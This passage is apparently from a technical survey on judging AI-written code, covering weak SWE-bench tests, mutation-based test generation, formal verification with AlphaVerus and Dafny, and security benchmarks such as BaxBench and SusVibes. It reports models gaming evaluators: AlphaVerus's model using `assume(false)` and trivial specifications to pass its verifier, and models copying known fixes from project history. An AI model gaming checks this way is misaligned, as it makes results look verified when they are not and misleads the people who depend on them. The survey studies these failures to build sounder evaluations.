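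High coverage is weaker evidence, because a test can run a line without checking what it does. Suppose a bus company charges a reduced fare from age 65, and its program uses the condition `age >= 65`. Tests with passengers aged 30 and 80 run every line and take both branches. If a programmer writes `age > 65` by mistake, both tests still pass, and only a test with a passenger aged exactly 65 reveals the fault. The same tests would reach 100% coverage even if they ignored the function's result.

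Measurements on SWE-bench show that tests can leave much of the relevant code unrun, and that covering more lines can add little. Li and colleagues wrote new tests for 211 Verified tasks with weak tests, which raised the average share of lines run in the code around the fix from 40.8% to 51.6%. Yu, Cao and colleagues generated tests that rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 Verified tasks. Further tests for lines that had not yet run raised that number only to 198, while tests written to catch specific wrong patches raised it to 251.

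*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers of coding benchmarks measure test coverage and also check the tests by hand. Someone reading a test can notice that it ignores the returned value, which a coverage report would not show.

### Building new tests from planted faults

Mutation testing plants faults in a program to check whether its tests catch them. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and runs the tests. If any test fails, the fault has been caught. If they all pass, the changed program, called a mutant, has survived, and somebody should add a test that catches it. In the bus example, the surviving mutant shows that no test covers a passenger aged 65.

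Some mutants survive because they are still correct. A program that finds the largest number in a list might replace its current best whenever the next number is greater. Changing "greater" to "greater or equal" doesn't change the result, so no fair test can fail this mutant. Tools that build tests from mutants have to detect such cases, or they will produce tests that reject correct programs.

PROBE, the tool from Li and colleagues' paper, applies mutation testing to SWE-bench in four steps:

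1. **Plant faults.** PROBE changes the reference patch with 32 standard kinds of edit, and also asks a language model for subtly wrong versions. It filters out versions that seem equivalent to the original.
2. **Find the gaps.** It runs the benchmark's tests on each version and keeps those that pass.
3. **Write tests.** A language model compares each survivor with the reference patch and writes tests that should tell them apart.
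4. **Check the tests.** PROBE keeps a test only if the reference patch passes and at least one survivor fails. It also rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and discards any test that fails on the rewritten version. A language model then screens out other tests that depend on how the developers wrote the fix.

At least one wrong version passed the tests on 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). The standard edits produced such a version on 50 tasks, and the language model did on 380. The model could read the tests and was told to get past them, so the 77% measures how often the tests have a gap, not how often agents submit wrong patches that pass.

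SWE-ABS also generates wrong patches and writes tests to catch them, but it first adds tests for nearby code that the existing tests don't run. It then uses three language-model votes to judge whether each generated patch, or mutant, is equivalent to the reference patch. It adds a test when a wrong mutant passes and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one. If the votes are right, this can reduce false rejects as well as false accepts.

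Both tools start from a correct patch, which a search for a new algorithm doesn't have. Ordinary mutation testing needs only a working program and its tests. An engineer could therefore plant faults in the current program before starting a search and strengthen the evaluator until it catches them.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

UTBoost, the oldest of the three tools, doesn't use mutants. A language model reads the issue, the code and the original tests, and writes additional ones. The tool then looks for agents' patches that behave differently from the reference patch, and two of the researchers review each disagreement. The table gives the results of all three audits:

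| Audit | Passing patches examined | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, on 23 Lite tasks with weak tests | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| UTBoost, on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 (16%) |
| SWE-ABS, on all of Verified, 30 agents | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) |
| PROBE, on all of Verified, 10 agents | about 3,850 | 329 (9%) |

The total for PROBE follows from the agents' published scores. UTBoost's percentages apply only to tasks on which it had already found a problem, so they are weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

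The SWE-ABS and PROBE percentages differ by a factor of two, although they cover comparable sets of patches. For the five agents that appear in both papers' detailed results, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 14.4 percentage points and PROBE by 7.0. The leading agent in the SWE-ABS audit, a version of Trae, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% with SWE-ABS's tests and to 72.4% with PROBE's. SWE-ABS may have found more faults, or its tests may require more than the issues specified.

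The researchers' own reviews suggest that most of the rejections are right. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the patches that PROBE rejected and judged them all invalid, though they also mention one ambiguous case. Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 of the patches their own tool rejected and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. In both papers, the reviewers had built the tool, and independent reviewers might have been more lenient.

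None of these audits is likely to have found all the wrong patches. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same ten agents as PROBE. UTBoost rejected 129 patches, but only 14 of these were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. A patch that passes both may still contain a fault that neither tool checks for.

SWE-bench accepted some wrong patches because its parser misread the test results. The parser extracts the names of passed and failed tests from a text log, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that it often misread entries that ran over two lines. In one case it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such mistakes affected more than half the tasks in both Lite and Verified. Correcting them, without adding new tests, exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

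### Correct patches that fail

All three audits started with patches that had passed, so they could find only false accepts in the original tests. Finding false rejects requires looking at patches that failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) did this for 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138:

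- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** required a particular implementation. In the task pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests even start.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked features that the task did not ask for. In sympy-18199, the developers' pull request fixed three separate issues. The task describes one of them, but its tests cover all three.
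- **Other flaws (5.1%)** fitted neither group.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is probably much higher than the rate in the rest of Verified. That percentage is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it memorized the developers' solution during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django release had introduced it. Besides lowering scores overall, tests that are too narrow can therefore rank a model that was trained on the solution above one that solved the problem independently.

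OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken. This may be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

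Unlike the 59.4%, this figure includes false accepts. On 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' most common choice for the main problem was weak tests, which pass incomplete solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal audit of the full set, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. This range excludes weak tests, so it fits OpenAI's estimate reasonably well.

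Models can pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that they pass. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses may explain others. Copying is another explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history instead of solving the tasks.

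### When a stricter test becomes unfair

Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests that SWE-ABS had added and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%), some depended on details of the reference patch, even after an automatic step designed to remove such details. They revised the tests by hand before reporting the 2,184 rejections. Nearly a quarter of those rejections come from the 53 tasks. Without these tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15% of the 11,041 patches instead of 20%.

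PROBE's checks removed 302 of the 1,316 tests it had generated, or 23%, for the same reason. Rewriting the reference patch works well for detecting tests that depend on names or the exact form of the code. It is less likely to detect a test that rejects a different design, because the rewritten versions all solve the problem the same way. Such designs are common enough to matter. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in form from the developers' patches, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

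Reviewers can also disagree about what an issue requires. The test with a numerical password in django-10973 rejects 25 patches, and Yu, Cao and colleagues count all of them as wrong. But by their summary, the issue only requires Django to pass the password in a new way, and doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers. A strict reader could call the new test too wide, like the ones OpenAI found in sympy-18199. The case for the test is that a change to how Django passes passwords shouldn't cause errors for some users. Whether the test is fair depends on whether numerical passwords worked before or the project promises to support them, and reviewers can't determine that by comparing the two patches.

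Wu and colleagues recommend keeping a difference in behaviour separate from a judgment that the patch is wrong, and letting reviewers record uncertainty. In a program search, such patches would go to a person instead of getting a failing score.

### Judging tests against many patches

Researchers usually call a generated test good if it fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch. The narrow test in pylint-4551 and the original test in django-11276 both meet this standard. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) sets a harder standard. They collected 82,579 patches that AI agents had written for 619 tasks, including 342 from SWE-bench Pro. About a third of the patches passed the official tests.

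A coding agent then writes a test suite for each task. The suite must fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, and it should also accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. These are some of the results:

| Agent's model | Reference patch recognised | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
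| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall result, yet its tests rejected about half of the correct patches on an average task. The last column is demanding because a suite must classify about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches without a mistake. Lu and colleagues also removed the tasks that were easy for most of the agents they tried. The low scores show that accepting the reference patch proves little about a test, but given these conditions, they don't mean that generated tests are useless.

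The best balance between accepting incorrect patches and rejecting correct ones depends on how the tests are used. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones. Suppose that one patch in ten is correct, that both models' average rates apply to the task, and that a search picks at random among the patches that pass. By the formula for repeated sampling, about 33% of the patches that pass GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct, compared with about 25% for Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter tests are therefore better for this search, provided it can make more attempts. On a benchmark, where each agent submits one patch per task, they would fail half of the agents' correct patches.

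Lu and colleagues' labels come from the official tests, which can be wrong. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that can listen on several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests had rejected because of the order. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests had accepted. The benchmark counts both results as mistakes, but the issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list. Lu and colleagues had used a language model and then a manual review to try to remove tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation, but this task passed both checks.

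## AlphaVerus: replacing test cases with machine-checked proofs

Tests check a program only on chosen inputs, which is one reason wrong patches pass on SWE-bench. A machine-checked proof can cover every permitted input. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that searches for Rust programs and keeps only those that come with such a proof. Instead of test cases, the search needs a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. If the specification omits a requirement, a useless program can still pass.

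### Proving that a program finds the maximum

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which is software that checks proofs about programs. This Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
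  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Three kinds of line state what must be true:

- `requires` gives a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle. Here the list must have at least one item.
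- `ensures` gives a postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes. Here no item is larger than the result `m`, and `m` is one of the items.
- `invariant` gives a loop invariant, which must be true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here `m` is the largest of the first `i` items.

The preconditions and postconditions form the specification. The invariants belong to the proof. The verifier turns all of them into logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. For this loop, the argument has three steps:

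1. **Start:** `m` is the first item and `i` is 1, so `m` is the largest of the first `i` items.
2. **Each pass:** If `m` is the largest of the first `i` items, then comparing it with the next item makes it the largest of the first `i + 1`.
3. **End:** The loop stops when `i` equals the length of the list, so `m` is the largest of all the items.

The verifier also checks that the program never reads beyond the end of the list and that the loop finishes. The second step works for any value of `i`, so the proof covers lists of every length, and the verifier never has to run the program. Without the invariants, the verifier would reject this program even though it is correct.

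Deleting one line of the specification can make it too weak. Without the first postcondition, the result only has to be in the list, so a program that always returns the first item passes. Without the second, the result only has to be at least as large as every item, so if the items are 32-bit integers, a program can return the largest one, 2,147,483,647, for every list. Both programs have valid proofs, and a search may well find them first because they are easy to verify. An overly strict precondition causes the same problem. If it requires the list to have exactly one item, a program that always returns the first item passes.

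### How AlphaVerus searches

AlphaVerus uses Verus, a verifier for Rust. When Aggarwal and colleagues built it, fewer than ten public code repositories used Verus, so language models had few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore had a model, Llama 3.1 70B, translate 562 existing Dafny programs. Each round has three stages:

1. **Exploration.** The model writes many translations of each program, including its specification and proof. Verified translations go straight to filtering. If there are none, those with valid syntax go on to refinement.
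2. **Refinement.** The model receives a failed program with the verifier's error messages and writes repaired versions. These form a tree, and the search spends more attempts on the branches with higher scores.
3. **Filtering.** The system discards verified programs whose specifications are trivial or do not match the original.

Successful translations and repairs then become examples in later prompts, so the model improves without further training.

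The refinement score gives partial credit. If V functions pass the verifier, U do not, and the verifier reports E errors and W warnings, the score is

(V − αE − βW) / (V + U),

where α and β set the penalties. With α = 0.5, a program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.5)/3, or 0.5. A repair that fixes the third function scores 1.

The system needs filters because the model writes the specifications too, and the verifier cannot check whether they mean the same as the originals. Aggarwal and colleagues use three. The first searches the text for commands that bypass the verifier. The second uses a language model to compare the translation with the original. The third prompts a model to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the model succeeds, the specification is too weak and the system discards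 it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the search on 100 programs without these filters. One translation used the command `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to treat a false statement as true. Anything follows from a false statement, so the verifier accepts any program that uses the command this way. That translation became an example for later rounds, and soon the model was using the command in every program. When the researchers blocked it, the model began using trivial specifications and a setting that allows infinite loops, which lets a program avoid violating its postconditions by never finishing.

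For the main test, the model received human-written specifications and had to write the program and the proof. A task counted as solved if any of 256 attempts passed the verifier. On 85 functions adapted from the HumanEval exercises, AlphaVerus solved 32.9%, compared with 11.8% for the same model without the translated examples and 27.1% for GPT-4o. The examples alone raised the total from 10 functions to 23, and refinement raised it to 28. Repeated repair without the tree search solved 25, so the tree search added only three.

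### Verified code in 2025 and 2026

Results now depend heavily on the proof language. In Dafny and Verus, a solver does much of the proving, but Verus programs must also handle machine-level details such as numbers too large to store. Lean usually requires the author to supply the proof steps. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language. Because those tasks only partly overlap across languages, *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides equivalent specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three.

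| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny was the easiest language for both models in the last two rows, but whether Verus or Lean was harder depended on the model. The textbook algorithms are also harder than most of the tasks in the larger benchmark.

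Models used to be much worse at writing proofs in Lean than at writing programs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of 189 tasks but completed only 4.9% of the proofs, with one attempt at each. In the original tests on *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the best systems solved only 1 of 161 problems. Each problem required an agent to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove it correct.

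In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) raised that to 59 with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. They also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. An agent based on GPT-5.4 wrote programs and proved them correct for 72 of 78 problems without such flaws.

Those problems are short exercises. *Vero* (2026) tests whole Lean repositories, and its best agent completed the code and proofs for 27 of 43. General coding agents do better on separate proof tasks, solving 93 to 100 of the 100 that *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) took from a larger benchmark.

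For Dafny, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used the verifier's error reports as a training reward. The reward starts with a weighted share of the proof obligations that the program meets, from 0 to 1, and then adds a bonus or penalties:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
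| Full proof, specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Assumes something it should prove | −2 or less |

The list of obligations is fixed in advance, so a model cannot raise the share it proves by adding easy ones. Training with partial credit increased the success rate on new tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions reached 71.0%. This comparison is unusually direct evidence for the value of partial credit.

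### What the proof settles and what it leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input the precondition allows. The evolved load balancer that tried to read 20 entries from a list of 8 could not have passed a verifier unless its precondition excluded such short lists. A verifier can therefore accept a wrong program only when the specification fails to rule out the error, but such specifications can be common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

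Specifications often omit speed. A slow sorting algorithm and a fast one can satisfy the same specification. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially. Zhao and colleagues asked for particular algorithms and used a language model to check that the verified programs implemented them. This lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some of the rejected programs had bypassed the verifier, while others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A program search can require each program to have a proof, then score those that do by their measured speed.

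The proof may also be about a different program from the one people run. Ma and colleagues used 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified, each with a simplified Python program that models the behaviour the issue requires. Their trained agent verified the simplified program on every held-out task. When it also had to write a patch for the real project, only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. Some of the others may have been correct but failed unfair tests.

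The evaluator also has to reject commands such as `assume(false)` and Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and check that the submitted specification matches the original. Even then, a bug in the verifier could cause it to accept a false proof.

Even a correct proof about source code assumes that the compiler, operating system and hardware behave as expected. A verified compiler removes the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. Such compilers are becoming easier to build on. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported one to Lean in six weeks.

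### Testing a specification

A specification can be wrong in two directions, because it can allow too much or too little. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, test both its precondition and its postcondition for each kind of error. For the maximum of a list, the four kinds of test could look like this:

| Test | Example | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | [2, 2] | The precondition requires all items to differ |
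| Reject an invalid input | [ ] | The precondition allows an empty list |
| Accept a correct output | 3 for [3, 1, 2] | The result must be larger than every item |
| Reject a wrong output | 5 for [3, 1, 2] | The result need not be in the list |

Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site where participants write inputs to break one another's solutions. Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs in the tests come from those attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex did so on 57.8%. If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, which a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%, so such tests alone miss many weak specifications.

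A model that can write correct code for a problem may still specify it incorrectly. The researchers tested GPT-5.3 Codex's Python code on 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, and the code solved 153 of them. The model was also an unreliable reviewer of its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Whole programs can test a specification too. AlphaVerus's third filter looks for a bad program that satisfies it. For some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues similarly showed that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. This check, which resembles planting faults to test a test suite, shows that each clause is needed but not that the clauses together are enough.

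A good program should also pass, because otherwise the specification may contradict itself and be impossible to meet. CLEVER's scoring didn't guard against this, and it counted two specifications as equivalent if no program could satisfy either. Claude Opus 4.6 proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring a program that provably meets each specification. That would not expose a specification that is too weak, and Claude also proved programs correct against 34 of CLEVER's flawed references.

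### When a specification is easier to review than a program

A person still has to check whether the specification matches what was intended. Supporters of verified code can argue that this is easier than reviewing a program, since a specification can be shorter and leave out how the program works. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. Reviewing the specification instead of the code saves more work in a program search, because one review covers thousands of candidates.

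This answer is convincing when a result is much easier to describe than to compute. The two postconditions for the maximum stay the same no matter how complicated the program is. For the 456-line placement algorithm that Engram evolved, a few lines of specification could require every model to fit on its GPU, but they would not guarantee a good placement.

The advantage shrinks when the requirements consist of many special cases. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. Ma and colleagues report a median of 16 lines for the Dafny tasks and 117 for those based on real projects. A reviewer also has to check any definitions the specification uses.

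Short specifications can still be hard to read correctly. Of the 80 flawed references in CLEVER, 48 contained mistakes in how they expressed an idea in Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for the maximum of a list might say "the list is non-empty and the result is in it" when it should say "if the list is non-empty, the result is in it". No program can satisfy the first version for an empty list. A reviewer could easily overlook the difference, but a test with an empty list would reveal it.

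## Security: scoring programs by attacking them

A proof covers every permitted input, but only for the requirements in the specification, which often omits security. An evaluator can test security more directly by attacking the running program and checking whether the attack succeeds.

### A download function that serves the wrong files

Ordinary tests use the kinds of input that ordinary users send. If a bug appears in only one request in a million, a test suite will probably miss it and few users will encounter it. But if the bug is a vulnerability, an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly.

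Suppose a website lets visitors download files from the folder `/srv/files`:

```python
def download(name):
    return open("/srv/files/" + name).read()
```

One functional test requests `report.txt` and checks its contents, and another requests a missing file and expects an error. The function passes both. But `..` in a file path means the folder above, so a request for `../accounts.txt` returns a file from `/srv` that visitors should never see. This kind of vulnerability is called path traversal.

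A security test can catch it in three steps:

1. Put a file containing random text outside the download folder.
2. Request that file through a path that leads out of the folder.
3. Fail the program if its response contains the random text.

A programmer can fix the function by making it work out the file's final location and refuse the request if that location is outside the folder. A function that refused every request would also pass the security test, so the evaluator still needs the functional tests.

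### BaxBench: attacks on whole applications

BaxBench, introduced in 2025, applies such tests to web backends, the server programs that handle requests from websites and apps. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) describe how it works. Each of its 28 scenarios has three parts:

- **Specification:** a description of the application in ordinary language, and a formal list of its endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests) with their inputs and outputs.
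- **Functional tests:** requests that check whether the application does what the specification asks.
- **Exploits:** attacks that security experts wrote for weaknesses that a careless programmer might introduce in this application.

A model has to write each application in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The evaluator starts each program in an isolated container and runs the functional tests and then the exploits against it. Both work through the endpoints, so the same tests can check a program in any language. The exploits can also inspect the program's files, database, and use of memory and processing time. For example, an attack meant to overload the server succeeds if resource use climbs too high.

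A program counts as a success only if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds. *RiskyPy* (2026) names three older benchmarks that looked for vulnerabilities without running the code to see whether it worked, so a program that did nothing could score well on them.

In the first results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest functionality score, writing correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Newer models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a published joint success rate of 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

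The framework may account for part of such scores, since some frameworks block common attacks by default. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran 33 exploit tests on web applications produced in 12 sessions with two coding agents. They concluded that the headline scores mostly reflected the frameworks.

### SusVibes: features that people once got wrong

BaxBench asks for new applications, but most programming changes existing ones. SusVibes tests this with features that human programmers first wrote insecurely and later fixed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built each task as follows:

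1. They found a recorded change that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project and also changed its tests.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable.
3. A coding agent deleted the feature, and another wrote a request to restore it without mentioning security.
4. They ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both.

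About 20,000 vulnerability records yielded 186 tasks, which come from 100 projects and cover 79 types of weakness. On average, a task has about 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, and its reference solution changes 175 lines.

Tests written for a past fix can be too narrow, as on SWE-bench. Five engineers reviewed the security tests of the last 200 candidate tasks. Of these tests, 6.5% depended on the developers' implementation, and another 44.0% checked the right property but might reject some secure alternatives. They rewrote such tests where they could, which left the final 186 tasks.

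The best functional result in the paper came from Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model passed both on more than 12.9% of the tasks. Claude passed both on 15.4% of tasks when the reference solution changed one file, but on only 3.0% when it changed more than two.

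One of the insecure solutions was a Django function that checks passwords. It gave the right answers, but it returned immediately if an account had no usable password, while the secure version does about the same amount of work for every account. An attacker could therefore time the responses to find out which usernames exist. Functional tests that compare only the answers cannot detect this.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, tested three models with Anthropic's Claude Code agent for the security company Endor Labs, which maintains an older version of SusVibes with 200 tasks:

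| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure, counting memorised fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 31.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a joint rate of 7.8% on Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, the leaderboard for the same version. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests. These results are not directly comparable with the paper's, because the tasks differ and Compagna excludes overly strict ones from the percentages.

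The last column matters because SusVibes uses public fixes, which a model may have seen in training. Compagna gives no credit for a solution if a language model reviews the agent's work and confirms that the agent recalled or copied the known fix. Opus 5 would rank first if such solutions counted, so the ranking depends on how well this review distinguishes recall from reasoning. Compagna's earlier post, *Recall not reasoning* (2026), reported that leaked files and recalled fixes had inflated scores and that an older version of the review had missed this.

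### Does security guidance cost functionality?

A model may write insecure code because it does not know how to prevent a weakness, or because nobody said that prevention was required. If the second reason is common, guidance should help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried three prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes:

| Prompt | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
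| Agent first lists the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the weakness being tested | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Both kinds of specific guidance raised the joint rate, but by only about five or six tasks out of 186. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been correct and secure stopped working. The agent was also poor at predicting weaknesses. It listed about seven types per task, yet even when its solution was secure, it missed a third of the types that the tests targeted.

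Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 security requirements that an agent had selected from a manual, based on the description of the task. The table shows the results for BaxBench's 28 scenarios in FastAPI, a Python framework:

| Guidance | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of functional programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
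| Reminder naming the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

With the manual, only one more program was both functional and secure. The share in the last column rose sharply mainly because fewer programs worked. An evaluator that reported only this share would make the manual look as good as the reminder, which produced five more successful programs. In practice, nobody could write such a reminder without knowing the attacks in advance.

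The benchmark's tests accounted for part of the loss of functionality. With the manual's requirements, the model failed six tasks that it had passed without guidance. The code had real errors on two of them and was stricter than the tests allowed on the other four. For instance, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a shorter one that the task had never mentioned. Many security engineers would prefer the stricter program, so these four failures are arguably false rejects.

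Farinha also ran 59 short Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, where a language model judges the test results. The requirements raised the number of programs that passed all the security tests from 26 to 46, while the number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets rose from 12 to 18, too small a difference to rule out chance. Farinha wrote the manual, and each experiment used one attempt per task, so the results need independent confirmation.

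Other methods show a similar pattern. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) presents BRACE, which guides a model on the risks of each task. BRACE improved security on BaxBench with a modest loss of functionality. *SecPI* (2026) instead trains models to reason about security. For the open model QwQ 32B, training raised the joint rate on *CWEval*, a benchmark with much smaller tasks, from 54.1% with a general security prompt to 60.7%. On BaxBench the joint rate barely moved, from 18.1% to 18.4%.

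Security guidance therefore seems to help most when it names the relevant weakness or the task is short. On whole applications, naming the tested weaknesses raised Claude Opus 4.5's joint rate from 61% to 82% in Farinha's test, and from 56.1% to 68.6% in BaxBench's published results. A program search can also give specific guidance after the first attempt by telling the model which attack succeeded. The experiments on SusVibes and BaxBench gave guidance only before the first attempt, so they did not test this.

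### Four ways to look for vulnerabilities

Attacks are one of four common ways to check a program automatically:

| Method | What it detects | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-based tests | Weaknesses that somebody thought to attack | Rare if the attack causes visible harm | Writing the attacks |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, even in code that no test runs | Common | Sorting through the warnings |
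| Fuzzing | Crashes, delays and broken rules on unexpected inputs | Few if the inputs and rules are right | Computing time, and writing the rules |
| Review by a language model | Flaws that depend on what the code is for | Vary by model | Model fees, and checking the findings |

A successful attack is strong evidence that a program is vulnerable. For example, the download function is vulnerable if it returns the random text from outside its folder. But a security expert needs about three hours to build one BaxBench scenario. Von Arx and colleagues' tool, AutoBaxBuilder, uses a language model to do most of this work for less than $4 per scenario. A person then spends about 15 minutes checking the result.

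AutoBaxBuilder checks each exploit on two versions of the same program, one vulnerable and one secure. The model makes the second version from the first by adding or removing the weakness, without seeing the exploit's code. The tool keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. This check, which resembles mutation testing, catches exploits that never work and exploits that flag safe programs. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that affects both versions, since the same model directs the whole process.

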